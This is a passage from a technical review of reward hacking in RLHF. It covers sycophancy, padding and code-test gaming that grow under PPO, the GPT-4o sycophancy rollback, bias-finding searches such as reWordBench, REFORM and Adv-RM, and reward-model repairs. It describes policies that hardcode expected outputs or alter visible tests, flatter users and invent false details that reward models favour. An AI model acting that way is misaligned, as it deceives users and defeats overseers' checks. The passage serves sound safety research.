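Studies of general benchmarks rarely measure how much a particular trigger grows during training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this in three scenarios. For sycophancy, they trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and measured how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. For length, they counted the tokens in each answer and compared the answers with reference summaries. For code, they gave the policy programming problems with visible tests, which it could pass by writing the expected outputs into its code or altering the tests.

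The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Behaviour | Starting model | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Average length | 142 tokens | 341 tokens | 261 tokens |
| Gaming the code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% |

Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B changed by similar amounts. The KL penalty reduced all three behaviours but left each well above its starting level. For Llama-3.1-8B, it also lowered the helpfulness score in the sycophancy scenario from 79.2 to 70.1.

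The increase in sycophancy is notably large, given that the human choices in HH-RLHF favour agreement only moderately. The comparison is loose because those choices and Beigi and colleagues' test involve different kinds of agreement, but it fits the earlier calculations in which optimisation turns a small score advantage into a large change in behaviour.

However, ordinary PPO also improved some measures of quality. Helpfulness in the sycophancy scenario rose from 44.8 to 79.2, and the share of programming problems solved on hidden tests rose from 31.6% to 37.1%. But Beigi and colleagues' training curves show true performance on code falling below that of the starting model, so the curves and the table may use different measures or stages of training.

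The three scenarios also differed in when true performance and the learned score diverged. In the sycophancy scenario, the two rose together for a long time first. In the length scenario, true performance peaked early and then declined. The two diverged earliest and most abruptly in the code scenario. A developer who checked a policy for sycophancy after brief training could therefore miss a problem that appeared later.

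Among the high-scoring answers that Beigi and colleagues examined, exploits outnumbered genuine answers 74 to 32 for sycophancy, 109 to 10 for length and 303 to 2 for code. An average over ordinary answers can hide these errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly criticises comparing average rewards, because differences among the highest-scoring answers influence the policy more.

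Adversarial Reward Auditing uses optimisation to look for such answers. One language model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that score highly on a fixed reward model. A classifier, the Auditor, learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity, while the Hacker learns to avoid detection. The researchers then train an ordinary policy with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y) \cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

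where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ controls how severely doubtful answers lose reward. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate was 36.4%, its average length 157 tokens and its rate of gaming 18.4%, all much lower than after ordinary PPO.

A Hacker trained only on code received no reward for sycophancy, but its sycophancy rate still rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. A slice would have trouble predicting this rise, because it tests what the reward model favours and this behaviour spread from another task. Beigi and colleagues did not compare matched-pair scores with their policies' later behaviour, so their results show how large the changes can be, but not whether a slice would have predicted them.

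### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data.

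Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also notes that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

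Several checks before release gave no clear warning of sycophancy. The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare model versions among a small group of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it did not use a test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release the new version.

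OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and may block a launch over behavioural problems.

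The case shows that good general results can hide a specific flaw. But the missing check was a test of the finished model, not necessarily a slice test of its reward signals. OpenAI hasn't described how those signals would have scored matched pairs.

A slice's result also depends on which reward signal it tests. Suppose a primary signal scores an agreeing answer 0.5 points below a correction, and a user-feedback signal scores it 0.9 points above. If feedback has 30% of the weight in the combined reward, the agreeing answer scores 0.08 points lower than the correction. At 40%, it scores 0.06 points higher. A slice applied only to the primary signal would show the correction ahead by 0.5 points in both cases. Developers who combine signals therefore need to test the combination they will use in training.

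### Slices as an early warning

The evidence supports using slices to find problems before training, although much of it is indirect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, best-of-N results usually moved in the direction that the reward model's score gaps predicted. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that policies trained with more robust reward models wrote answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. This links a reward model's robustness to the policy's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that a verbosity slice can measure robustness.

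Some flaws also seem simple enough for a slice to catch. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which led to over-optimisation. A designer could have tested for this by adding an apology to answers that didn't need one. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. RewardBench scores did not reliably identify the better reward model for this training, and a length slice would have tested the relevant behaviour more directly.

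An optimised policy is worth testing directly because its behaviour also depends on things a slice leaves out: the starting policy, the optimisation method and the length of training. Malik and colleagues' results for mismatched lineages show that this dependence matters in practice. In another case, a preference model reduced some forms of sycophancy when used for best-of-N selection, but training that used the same model increased others. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on fixed answers can't always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one.

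There is good reason to fix a reward model before training if it fails a slice by a large margin, the policy already produces that slice's trigger, and the worse answer scores above the policy's average. A pass is much weaker evidence that training will go well, because the slice covers only the versions of the trigger that its designer included. Relying on a pass is better supported for best-of-N with a small N than for long reinforcement learning.

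After scoring a slice, a developer can also use best-of-N as a check that takes less compute than a full training run. The developer samples 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, keeps the highest-scoring answer for each, and has people compare it with a randomly chosen answer from the same 64. This shows which of the starting policy's answers the reward model would promote. It won't reveal exploits that the starting policy almost never produces, so a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning still has to examine the trained policy.

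### An experiment to settle the question

To test whether slice scores predict policy behavior, researchers could train about 50 reward models that differ in how strongly they reward padding, flattery and needless refusals. They would record each model's slice scores and general accuracy, then publish predictions of how the policies will behave before training any of them. With 50 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 would have a confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.6, much narrower than with 13.

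Next, they would optimise at least two starting models against each reward model, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and save the policies at several levels of KL divergence. One starting model should share the reward models' lineage and one should not. Human raters who didn't know which policy had written an answer would judge its quality and record any padding, flattery or needless refusals, including forms absent from the slices.

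The researchers could then compare two forecasts for a held-out starting model. One would use the reward model's general accuracy and how often the starting model already showed each trigger, and the other would add the slice scores. If the second forecast were clearly better at predicting both the triggers and the loss of quality, slices would give a useful early warning even for reinforcement learning. If the second forecast were better for best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning, developers could rely on slices only for best-of-N. If policies trained on reward models with the same slice scores differed about as much as any other policies, only tests of the optimised policy would be informative.

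## Do three known triggers cover a reward model's weaknesses?

Researchers test for verbosity, flattery and needless refusals largely because people noticed them in chatbots' answers. These triggers are worth testing because policies do exploit them, but they may not cause a reward model's largest errors. Slices test only for flaws that people thought of in advance, and that is true even of RewardHackBench's 13 subcategories.

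*One Bias After Another* reports two less familiar biases alongside length and sycophancy. The reward models tested were sensitive to position, in both multiple-choice questions and free text. They also scored answers higher or lower for resembling the writing style of particular language models.

### How a few hundred pairs can create a trigger

New triggers may be common, because a small amount of training data can create one. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) planted biases towards bold text and lists. They took answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair in which an answer contained the formatting. They then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer marked as better.

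They trained a separate reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that also differed only in formatting. A reward model that ignored formatting would prefer the formatted answer about 50% of the time.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

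In a dataset of at most about 71,600 pairs, roughly 100 planted pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, and 500 created a strong preference for bold text.

An accidental bias would probably need more pairs than the planted one, because ordinary data is less consistent. Only formatting could explain the planted labels, and no formatted answer lost in the rest of the data. Still, the safety comparisons that accidentally led OpenAI's policy to refuse every harmless request also made up only about 1% of the training data.

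Zhang and colleagues planted biases towards bold text and lists in a reward model, and the policies they trained with it exploited both. Policies that kept generating new answers for the reward model to judge, through PPO or repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, used more bold text and more lists than one trained on a single fixed set of answers.

Developers can also miss a formatting bias while repairing other biases. FsfairX, one of the reward models from the refusal tests, preferred bold text in 95.5% of pairs and lists in 68.5%. After another group retrained it to remove several other biases, it still preferred bold text in 77.5% of pairs, and its preference for lists rose to 84%.

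### Rewording an existing benchmark

An easy way to look for unknown weaknesses is to change the pairs in an existing benchmark without changing which answer is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to pairs from RewardBench. Some were mechanical, such as surrounding the text with quotation marks. Others imitated ordinary noise, such as typos and speech-recognition errors, and some applied only to code, mathematics or safety. Most changes affected both answers in the same way, so the original labels still applied even if both answers became slightly worse.

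The researchers tested seven of the highest-scoring scalar reward models on RewardBench, three generative ones and GPT-4o. Accuracy fell for scalar and generative models, both small and large, in some cases below 50%. The scalar model that scored best on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong solution always puts it under a heading, so a reward model can choose correctly by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The mathematics was the same, so the model must have relied on format in at least 22% of the pairs. The original score therefore overstated the model's mathematical ability.

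A policy could not exploit some of the failures on reWordBench. In one test, the researchers placed the better answer in the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, and the accuracy of a reward model they had trained fell from 85.5% to 28.2%. That is a serious inconsistency, but a policy in training can't edit the user's prompt, though it can choose to put its own answer in a box.

reWordBench also provides some evidence that different weaknesses share a cause. Wu and colleagues trained reward models to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, by minimising the average of

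$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here s is the rating in the training data, ỹ is a paraphrase of answer y, and α sets the penalty for scoring the two differently. The training used only paraphrases, but it also helped with the other changes. On RewardBench's harder chat pairs, those changes lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 17.1 percentage points on average, and the new model's by 8.9. But the training lowered accuracy on the unchanged pairs from 70.6% to 66.4%. If weaknesses share causes, a slice may reveal something about errors it doesn't directly test, though this training left about half of the drop.

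### Proposing biases in plain language

reWordBench's designers still had to think of each change. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose the features instead. They applied the method to Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models from the length and sycophancy tests.

The search starts with a topic, such as requests for help with Python code. Several language models answer prompts on that topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers and scores, then suggests features that seem more common in the high-scoring answers. A rewriting model then produces matched pairs of answers with and without each suggested feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's score on average but an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answer with it less than half the time.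 The search keeps the most promising features, uses a language model to generate variations and repeats the test. Three rewriting models produce the final test pairs, so the result is less likely to come from one model's quirks.

The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from seven of them. On new prompts, ten passed a strict statistical test for both the reward model and the judge. The most surprising discovery was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. The discovery began with a typo in one sampled answer.

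| Round | Feature | Average change in score | Judge prefers the answer with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that stopped after one round would have missed the bias. Wang and colleagues found that several rounds worked better than proposing the same number of features in one round, but they ran the comparison only once.

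Another bias seems more dangerous. For questions about events that never happened, the search generated the hypothesis that the reward model favoured quotations attributed to a named official. The researchers then wrote a broader hypothesis by hand, covering answers that give specific false details about the event. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, equivalent to a 93% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred the answers with invented details only 16% of the time.

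Some of the 17 candidates resemble known triggers, such as praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance or writing long bullet points where short ones would do, but none is a refusal. The researchers discouraged features that require major changes to an answer and told the rewriting models not to change its length much, so the search was unlikely to find padding or refusals. Its results can't show that those triggers are less important than the new ones.

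To check what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure". The first round could propose the right feature even when random noise nearly hid the bonus. It did much worse when almost none or almost all of the sampled answers had the feature. Later rounds can find rarer features, as they did with triple spaces, but that example depended on a lucky typo.

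A bias may also appear only on certain prompts. On a broad mixture of prompts, the Skywork model favoured bold text but none of six other formatting features. On questions about how to do everyday tasks, it strongly favoured lists as well. A formatting slice built from general questions would have missed the bias towards lists.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) found six possible biases in a 7-billion-parameter reward model from explanations of just 50 scored pairs. The biases included redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Redundant elaboration is a form of verbosity, so an open-ended search can find known triggers as well as new ones.

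### Searching with the reward model's own scores

Researchers can also search for individual answers with the wrong score, without first describing a feature. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide the writing of such answers. An answer counts as a failure only if it is clearly good but the reward model scores it below the other answer in its pair, or clearly bad but the model scores it above the other.

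To find bad answers with high scores, the researchers first train a policy on preference pairs with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, the search considers the policy's most likely next tokens and chooses the token v that maximises

$$r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where y with the subscript <i is the answer so far and π⁻ is the badly trained policy. The first term raises the score, and the second keeps the text fluent. To find good answers with low scores, the search uses a normally trained policy and looks for tokens that lower the score.

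Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models trained on two datasets about helpfulness and safety. They compared it with random changes to the text and with a method that asks a language model to vary chosen attributes. REFORM found both bad answers that the reward models scored too high and good answers that they scored too low. The simpler methods could find the first kind but largely failed to find the second.

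Slices for verbosity, flattery and refusals mostly test whether a bad answer scores too high. Scoring good answers too low is also a problem, because training then makes the policy produce them less often. *One Bias After Another* reports one example, a penalty for hedged correct answers, and REFORM's results suggest there are others that people wouldn't easily guess.

The researchers added corrected failures to the training data for about 5% of the original pairs and trained new reward models. These were less affected on average across padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, but did slightly worse with capital letters alone. On 512 unchanged test pairs from each dataset, the new models made three more mistakes on one and about nine more on the other.

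REFORM doesn't explain the failures it finds, so someone has to read the answers and work out what they have in common before building a slice from them. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check that the answers were still clearly good or bad, so mistakes by those models could be counted as failures of the reward model.

### Training a policy to find overrated answers

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to look for a reward model's errors. The method, Adv-RM, rewards the policy for answers that the reward model under test scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. Strong disagreement between the two suggests that the answer is unusual and probably bad.

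They tested three reward models that scored highly on RewardBench. For each method, human annotators compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the annotators considered the higher-scoring answer worse.

| Reward model | Replacing words with synonyms | Ordinary training continued too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma (27B) | 20% | 20% | 100% |
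| Llama-Nemotron (70B) | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron (340B) | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The search exposed a different weakness in each reward model. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Answers that fooled the Skywork model transferred only weakly to the others, and answers that fooled one Nemotron model didn't transfer to the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a slice built from one reward model's failures will test another.

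LLM judges didn't always agree with people about these answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, annotators considered 83% of Adv-RM's answers worse, but a 405-billion-parameter Llama judge agreed on only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may fool judges too. A search that uses a judge to pick the better answer, like Wang and colleagues', could miss such errors.

When the researchers added about 1,000 of Adv-RM's strange answers to the training data as losing answers, policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Adding more made the results worse, possibly because the answers were too similar to one another. Two rounds of the method took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

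Bukharin and colleagues report that policies that had simply trained for too long, by contrast, often gave good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. So the errors that a dedicated search finds most easily may not be the ones that ordinary training reaches first.

### Named slices and open-ended search

These results make it unlikely that verbosity, flattery and refusals cover all of a reward model's weaknesses. They don't show that these three triggers are minor, because none of the four searches compared the effect of its discoveries on a trained policy with the effect of the three triggers.

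The size of a scoring error isn't enough for such a ranking. Suppose a policy writes triple spaces in one answer per million and invents details in 10% of its answers about made-up events. With β at 1, the 0.41-point gain for triple spaces would raise their rate to roughly 1.5 per million, while the 2.52-point gain for invented details would raise their rate to roughly 58%. Even with β at 0.1, triple spaces would appear in only about 60 answers per million. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, but say it is hard to predict which ones.

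Named slices have some advantages over search. Anyone can read the pairs and dispute a label, and a developer can run the same pairs on every new version of a reward model. A search adapts to the reward model it tests, so its results are hard to compare. If it finds fewer failures after a repair, the reward model may have improved, or the search may have missed failures that remain. After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM could no longer find failures in the repaired reward model, but a different search might have found some.

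Each search also misses some errors. Adv-RM depends on disagreement between two reward models, so it can miss an error that both make. If both reward padding, a padded answer scores well on each, and training doesn't reward the policy for producing it. This method therefore has the most trouble finding the most widely shared biases. A simple verbosity slice would test for one of them directly.

Comparing two independent searches could give a rough estimate of how many biases both miss. If one finds 12 biases, the other finds 10 and three appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 3, or 40. Together the searches would have found 19 of them. The true total would probably be higher, since searches tend to find the same easily detected biases.

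The two approaches work best together. The features Wang and colleagues discovered are the easiest to turn into slices, because each already has a description and a way to write matched pairs. A developer could first check how often each feature appears in the starting policy's answers, then build slices for the common ones. The rare features are still worth checking for in the trained policy's answers.

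## Does removing one bias repair the reward model?

A developer who finds a bias can retrain the reward model on new pairs, remove part of its internal activity, or change the weights that turn this activity into a score. All three have improved results on slices that test for the targeted bias. But good slice results don't show that a policy trained on the repaired model will write better answers. In one experiment, a similar correction made the policy less accurate.

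### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the added feature, average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. No reward model could have removed all the disagreement, because the raters often disagreed with one another.

Adding too many pairs to correct a bias can reverse it. Suppose 1,000 training pairs differ only in padding, and the padded answer won 600 of them. The reward model then learns to add about 0.4 points for padding. If a developer adds 200 pairs in which the padded answer loses, wins and losses are equal, and the model learns to add nothing for padding. With 500 new pairs, the padded answer has 600 wins and 900 losses, so the model learns to subtract about 0.4 points for it. Adding some pairs in which the better answer is also the longer one would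 reduce this risk.

Liu and colleagues tested a similar repair on RewardHackBench, their set of matched good and flawed answers. They fine-tuned eight reward models on its small training set, mixed with five times as many general preference pairs. They targeted the three or four types of legal flaw that each model handled worst. The average gold-preference rate on those flaws rose from 62.3% to 69.6%, but individual gains ranged from 1.8 to 16.6 percentage points.

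### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* describes a repair that needs no retraining. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers collect hidden states for answers with a feature (h⁺) and without it (h⁻). The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that stands for the feature:

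$$p = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} \rVert}$$

For length, they compared verbose and concise correct solutions to the same arithmetic problems. For hedging, they compared the same answer with and without an opening expression of doubt. They then subtracted the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The product pᵀh measures how strongly the feature is present, and α sets how much of it to remove, with 1 removing all of it. To remove several features, the researchers make the features' directions perpendicular to one another, then subtract each in turn.

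The repair narrowed the gap between verbose and concise correct solutions, both in the older DeBERTa model, which favoured long solutions, and in newer models that penalised them. It did not lower accuracy on the concise solutions. It also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. After the repair, each model still scored the direct answer higher on questions it could rank correctly, and the hedged version higher on questions it got wrong.

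General accuracy changed little. The models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before the repairs, 69.3% after removing length bias and 70.1% after removing hedging bias. A statistical test ruled out a loss of more than five points, but that is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

Removing more of a feature isn't always better. In another test, the researchers attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each reward model's chosen answer, and checked whether the model preferred higher confidence when that answer was correct. The table shows the correlation between the confidence level each model preferred and whether its answer was correct.

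| Reward model | No repair | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing the bias completely doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two. This fits the information view, since the models' preference for confident statements partly reflected whether the answer was right.

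The repair failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user. The researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. They conclude that the agreement direction overlaps with signals the reward model needs. A model may represent "this matches what the user said" in much the same way whether or not the user is right, in which case subtracting the direction would penalise both kinds of agreement.

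### Editing the reward head

A scalar reward model's last step, the reward head, is usually a weighted sum of the hidden state, r = wᵀh. Liu and colleagues leave the hidden state alone and edit the weights w. For each targeted flaw, they find the training pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked answer, and average the difference between the hacked and gold hidden states. They combine these directions into a matrix P, which picks out the part of any vector lying along them, and compute

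$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

For a single direction and a linear reward head, this is mathematically the same as subtracting the direction from the hidden state. The two methods differ mainly in how they choose the direction. *One Bias After Another* uses pairs that differ in a named feature, while Liu and colleagues' method, HARVE, uses the reward model's own mistakes.

An invented example with hidden states of two numbers shows what α does. The first number measures accuracy and the second measures polish, and the reward head weights them 2 and 1. In the pairs the model gets wrong, the hacked answer has 0.2 less accuracy and 1 more polish on average, so it scores 0.6 points higher.

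| α | Weight on accuracy | Weight on polish | Hacked answer's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | +0.60 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 2.14 | 0.28 | −0.15 |
| 2.5 | 2.29 | −0.44 | −0.90 |

With α at 1, the two answers tie on average, so the gold answer reliably scores higher only if α is larger. But at 2.5, the reward model penalises polish even where it is warranted. Liu and colleagues chose a separate α for each reward model, and every value was above 1.

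The next table gives their results before and after the edit. The last column is the share of RM-Bench's hard comparisons in which the model prefers the helpful answer over a refusal when the request is harmless.

| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% | 51.2% → 61.6% |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% | 44.6% → 39.1% |
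| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% | 86.0% → 82.8% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% | 79.2% → 82.6% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 85.4% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% | 57.3% → 59.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% | 86.0% → 86.6% |
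| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% | 51.8% → 59.2% |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted flaws, though their published results for the eight models average 24.0. Both figures are far larger than the gain from fine-tuning. They also write that scores on the other flaws rose for all eight models, but their results show small drops for three.

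Some of the losses are larger. The smaller InternLM2 model was already below 50% on harmless requests, and the edit lowered its score by 5.5 points. The edit appears to have targeted, among other flaws, the replacement of answers with disclaimers, so an edit against one kind of excessive caution may have worsened another. The model also preferred refusals of harmful requests slightly less often (90.1%, down from 92.6%), which suggests that it became less accurate about refusals in general rather than more cautious. Elsewhere on RM-Bench, the GRM model fell from 36.2% to 28.9% in mathematics, and the smallest Skywork model fell from 44.2% to 37.1% in code.

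RewardHackBench also favours a strong edit. The worse answer in every pair has the planted flaw, so a reward model that penalises anything resembling the flaw will score well. Liu and colleagues chose α partly based on RM-Bench results, so those results aren't a fully independent check. They did not test the edited reward models in reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection.

On the targeted flaws, removing only a general style direction, based on the difference between long and short answers, lowered the gold-preference rate by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of each flaw's direction raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. The reward models' mistakes therefore seem to involve combinations of features, which a repair aimed at one named feature could miss.

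### Measuring a reward model's reliance on a feature

To analyse repairs, Lamparth and colleagues start by measuring how much a reward model relies on each surface feature. If Φ is a list of features, such as length and confidence, and r is the score, the linear reliance is

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

where the averages are over the audit distribution. These are the coefficients from an ordinary linear regression of score on features. The inverse matrix separates features that tend to occur together. Suppose length and confidence each add one point per standard deviation and have a correlation of 0.5. The average product of score and length is then 1.5, because longer answers also tend to be more confident. Multiplying by the inverse matrix recovers the true weight of 1 for each.

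The simplest repair subtracts the measured effect of the targeted feature i:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit distribution, this reduces reliance on feature i to exactly zero and leaves reliance on the other features unchanged. A developer who tests the repaired model on the same answers will therefore find the bias gone, whatever happens in training.

The measured reliance also depends on which answers the developer audits. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues gave a reward model a curved response to the targeted feature and used the same reward model and starting policy with two sets of audited answers. When the audited answers had average amounts of the feature, the measured reliance was +1.0, and subtracting that reliance lowered the true quality of the optimised policy's answers by 0.10. When the audited answers had much less of the feature, the measured reliance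 was −1.4, and subtracting it raised quality by 0.14.

### Possible outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward model with one optimised against the repaired model. They check whether true quality changed and whether any untargeted surface feature changed.

| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changed |
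|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Bias substitution occurs when optimisation exploits a feature correlated with the one the developer removed. The definition counts any change in another surface feature, even a decrease, so a repair that reduced both padding and flattery without changing quality would count as substitution. This is stricter than most developers would want.

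Overcorrection here means any loss of quality without a change in another surface feature. It can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried useful information. The developer can distinguish these causes by trying weaker versions of the repair. If one of them improves quality, the original correction was too strong, and if none does, the feature was probably useful.

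### A worked example with two surface features

This example adapts the proof by Lamparth and colleagues, using invented numbers. A reward model's score is the sum of length L, confidence C and true quality Q, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The repair removes L, so the new score is C + Q. In the audit set, L, C and Q are uncorrelated.

Suppose the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution, with correlations given by a matrix Σ. The penalised objective then produces a policy whose average features are

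$$\mu = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

where c lists the reward model's weights, (1, 1, 1) before the repair and (0, 1, 1) after it, and β is the penalty coefficient, here 1. A feature's average can rise because the reward model rewards it or because it accompanies another feature that the model rewards.

Four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence, before → after | Average quality, before → after | Outcome |
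|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's longer answers are better and less confident. Rewarding length therefore improved quality and limited the growth in confidence, even though length has no value in itself. Removing that reward lowers the quality of the answers and makes them more confident. In the first row, longer answers are worse, so removing the reward helps.

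All four rows use the same reward model, repair and audit set, so any score calculated from the audit set must also be the same, even if it uses the answers' true quality. These scores include ranking accuracy, agreement with human choices and the measured reliance on every feature.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring true quality and the other surface features in both optimised policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. A developer may not need to train these policies. If the audited answers come from the starting policy, the developer can estimate an optimised policy's averages by weighting each answer by e^(r/β).

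This shortcut fails when optimisation favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes. If the starting policy writes a highly rewarded answer 1% of the time, a sample of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none.

A repair can also change the spread of the scores. In the worked example, it reduces their standard deviation on the audit set from √3 (1.73) to √2 (1.41). Using the repaired scores with the same β is equivalent to rescaling them to the original spread and making the penalty 22% larger. Part of any change in the policy could therefore come from weaker optimisation. A test that checks only which answer scores higher can't detect the change in spread.

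### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in an actual training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, for 600 steps. Their training method, GRPO, makes an answer more likely if it scores above other answers to the same prompt. They subtracted a penalty for length from each score:

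$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

The experiment used penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each. The table compares the runs that had no penalty with those that had the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
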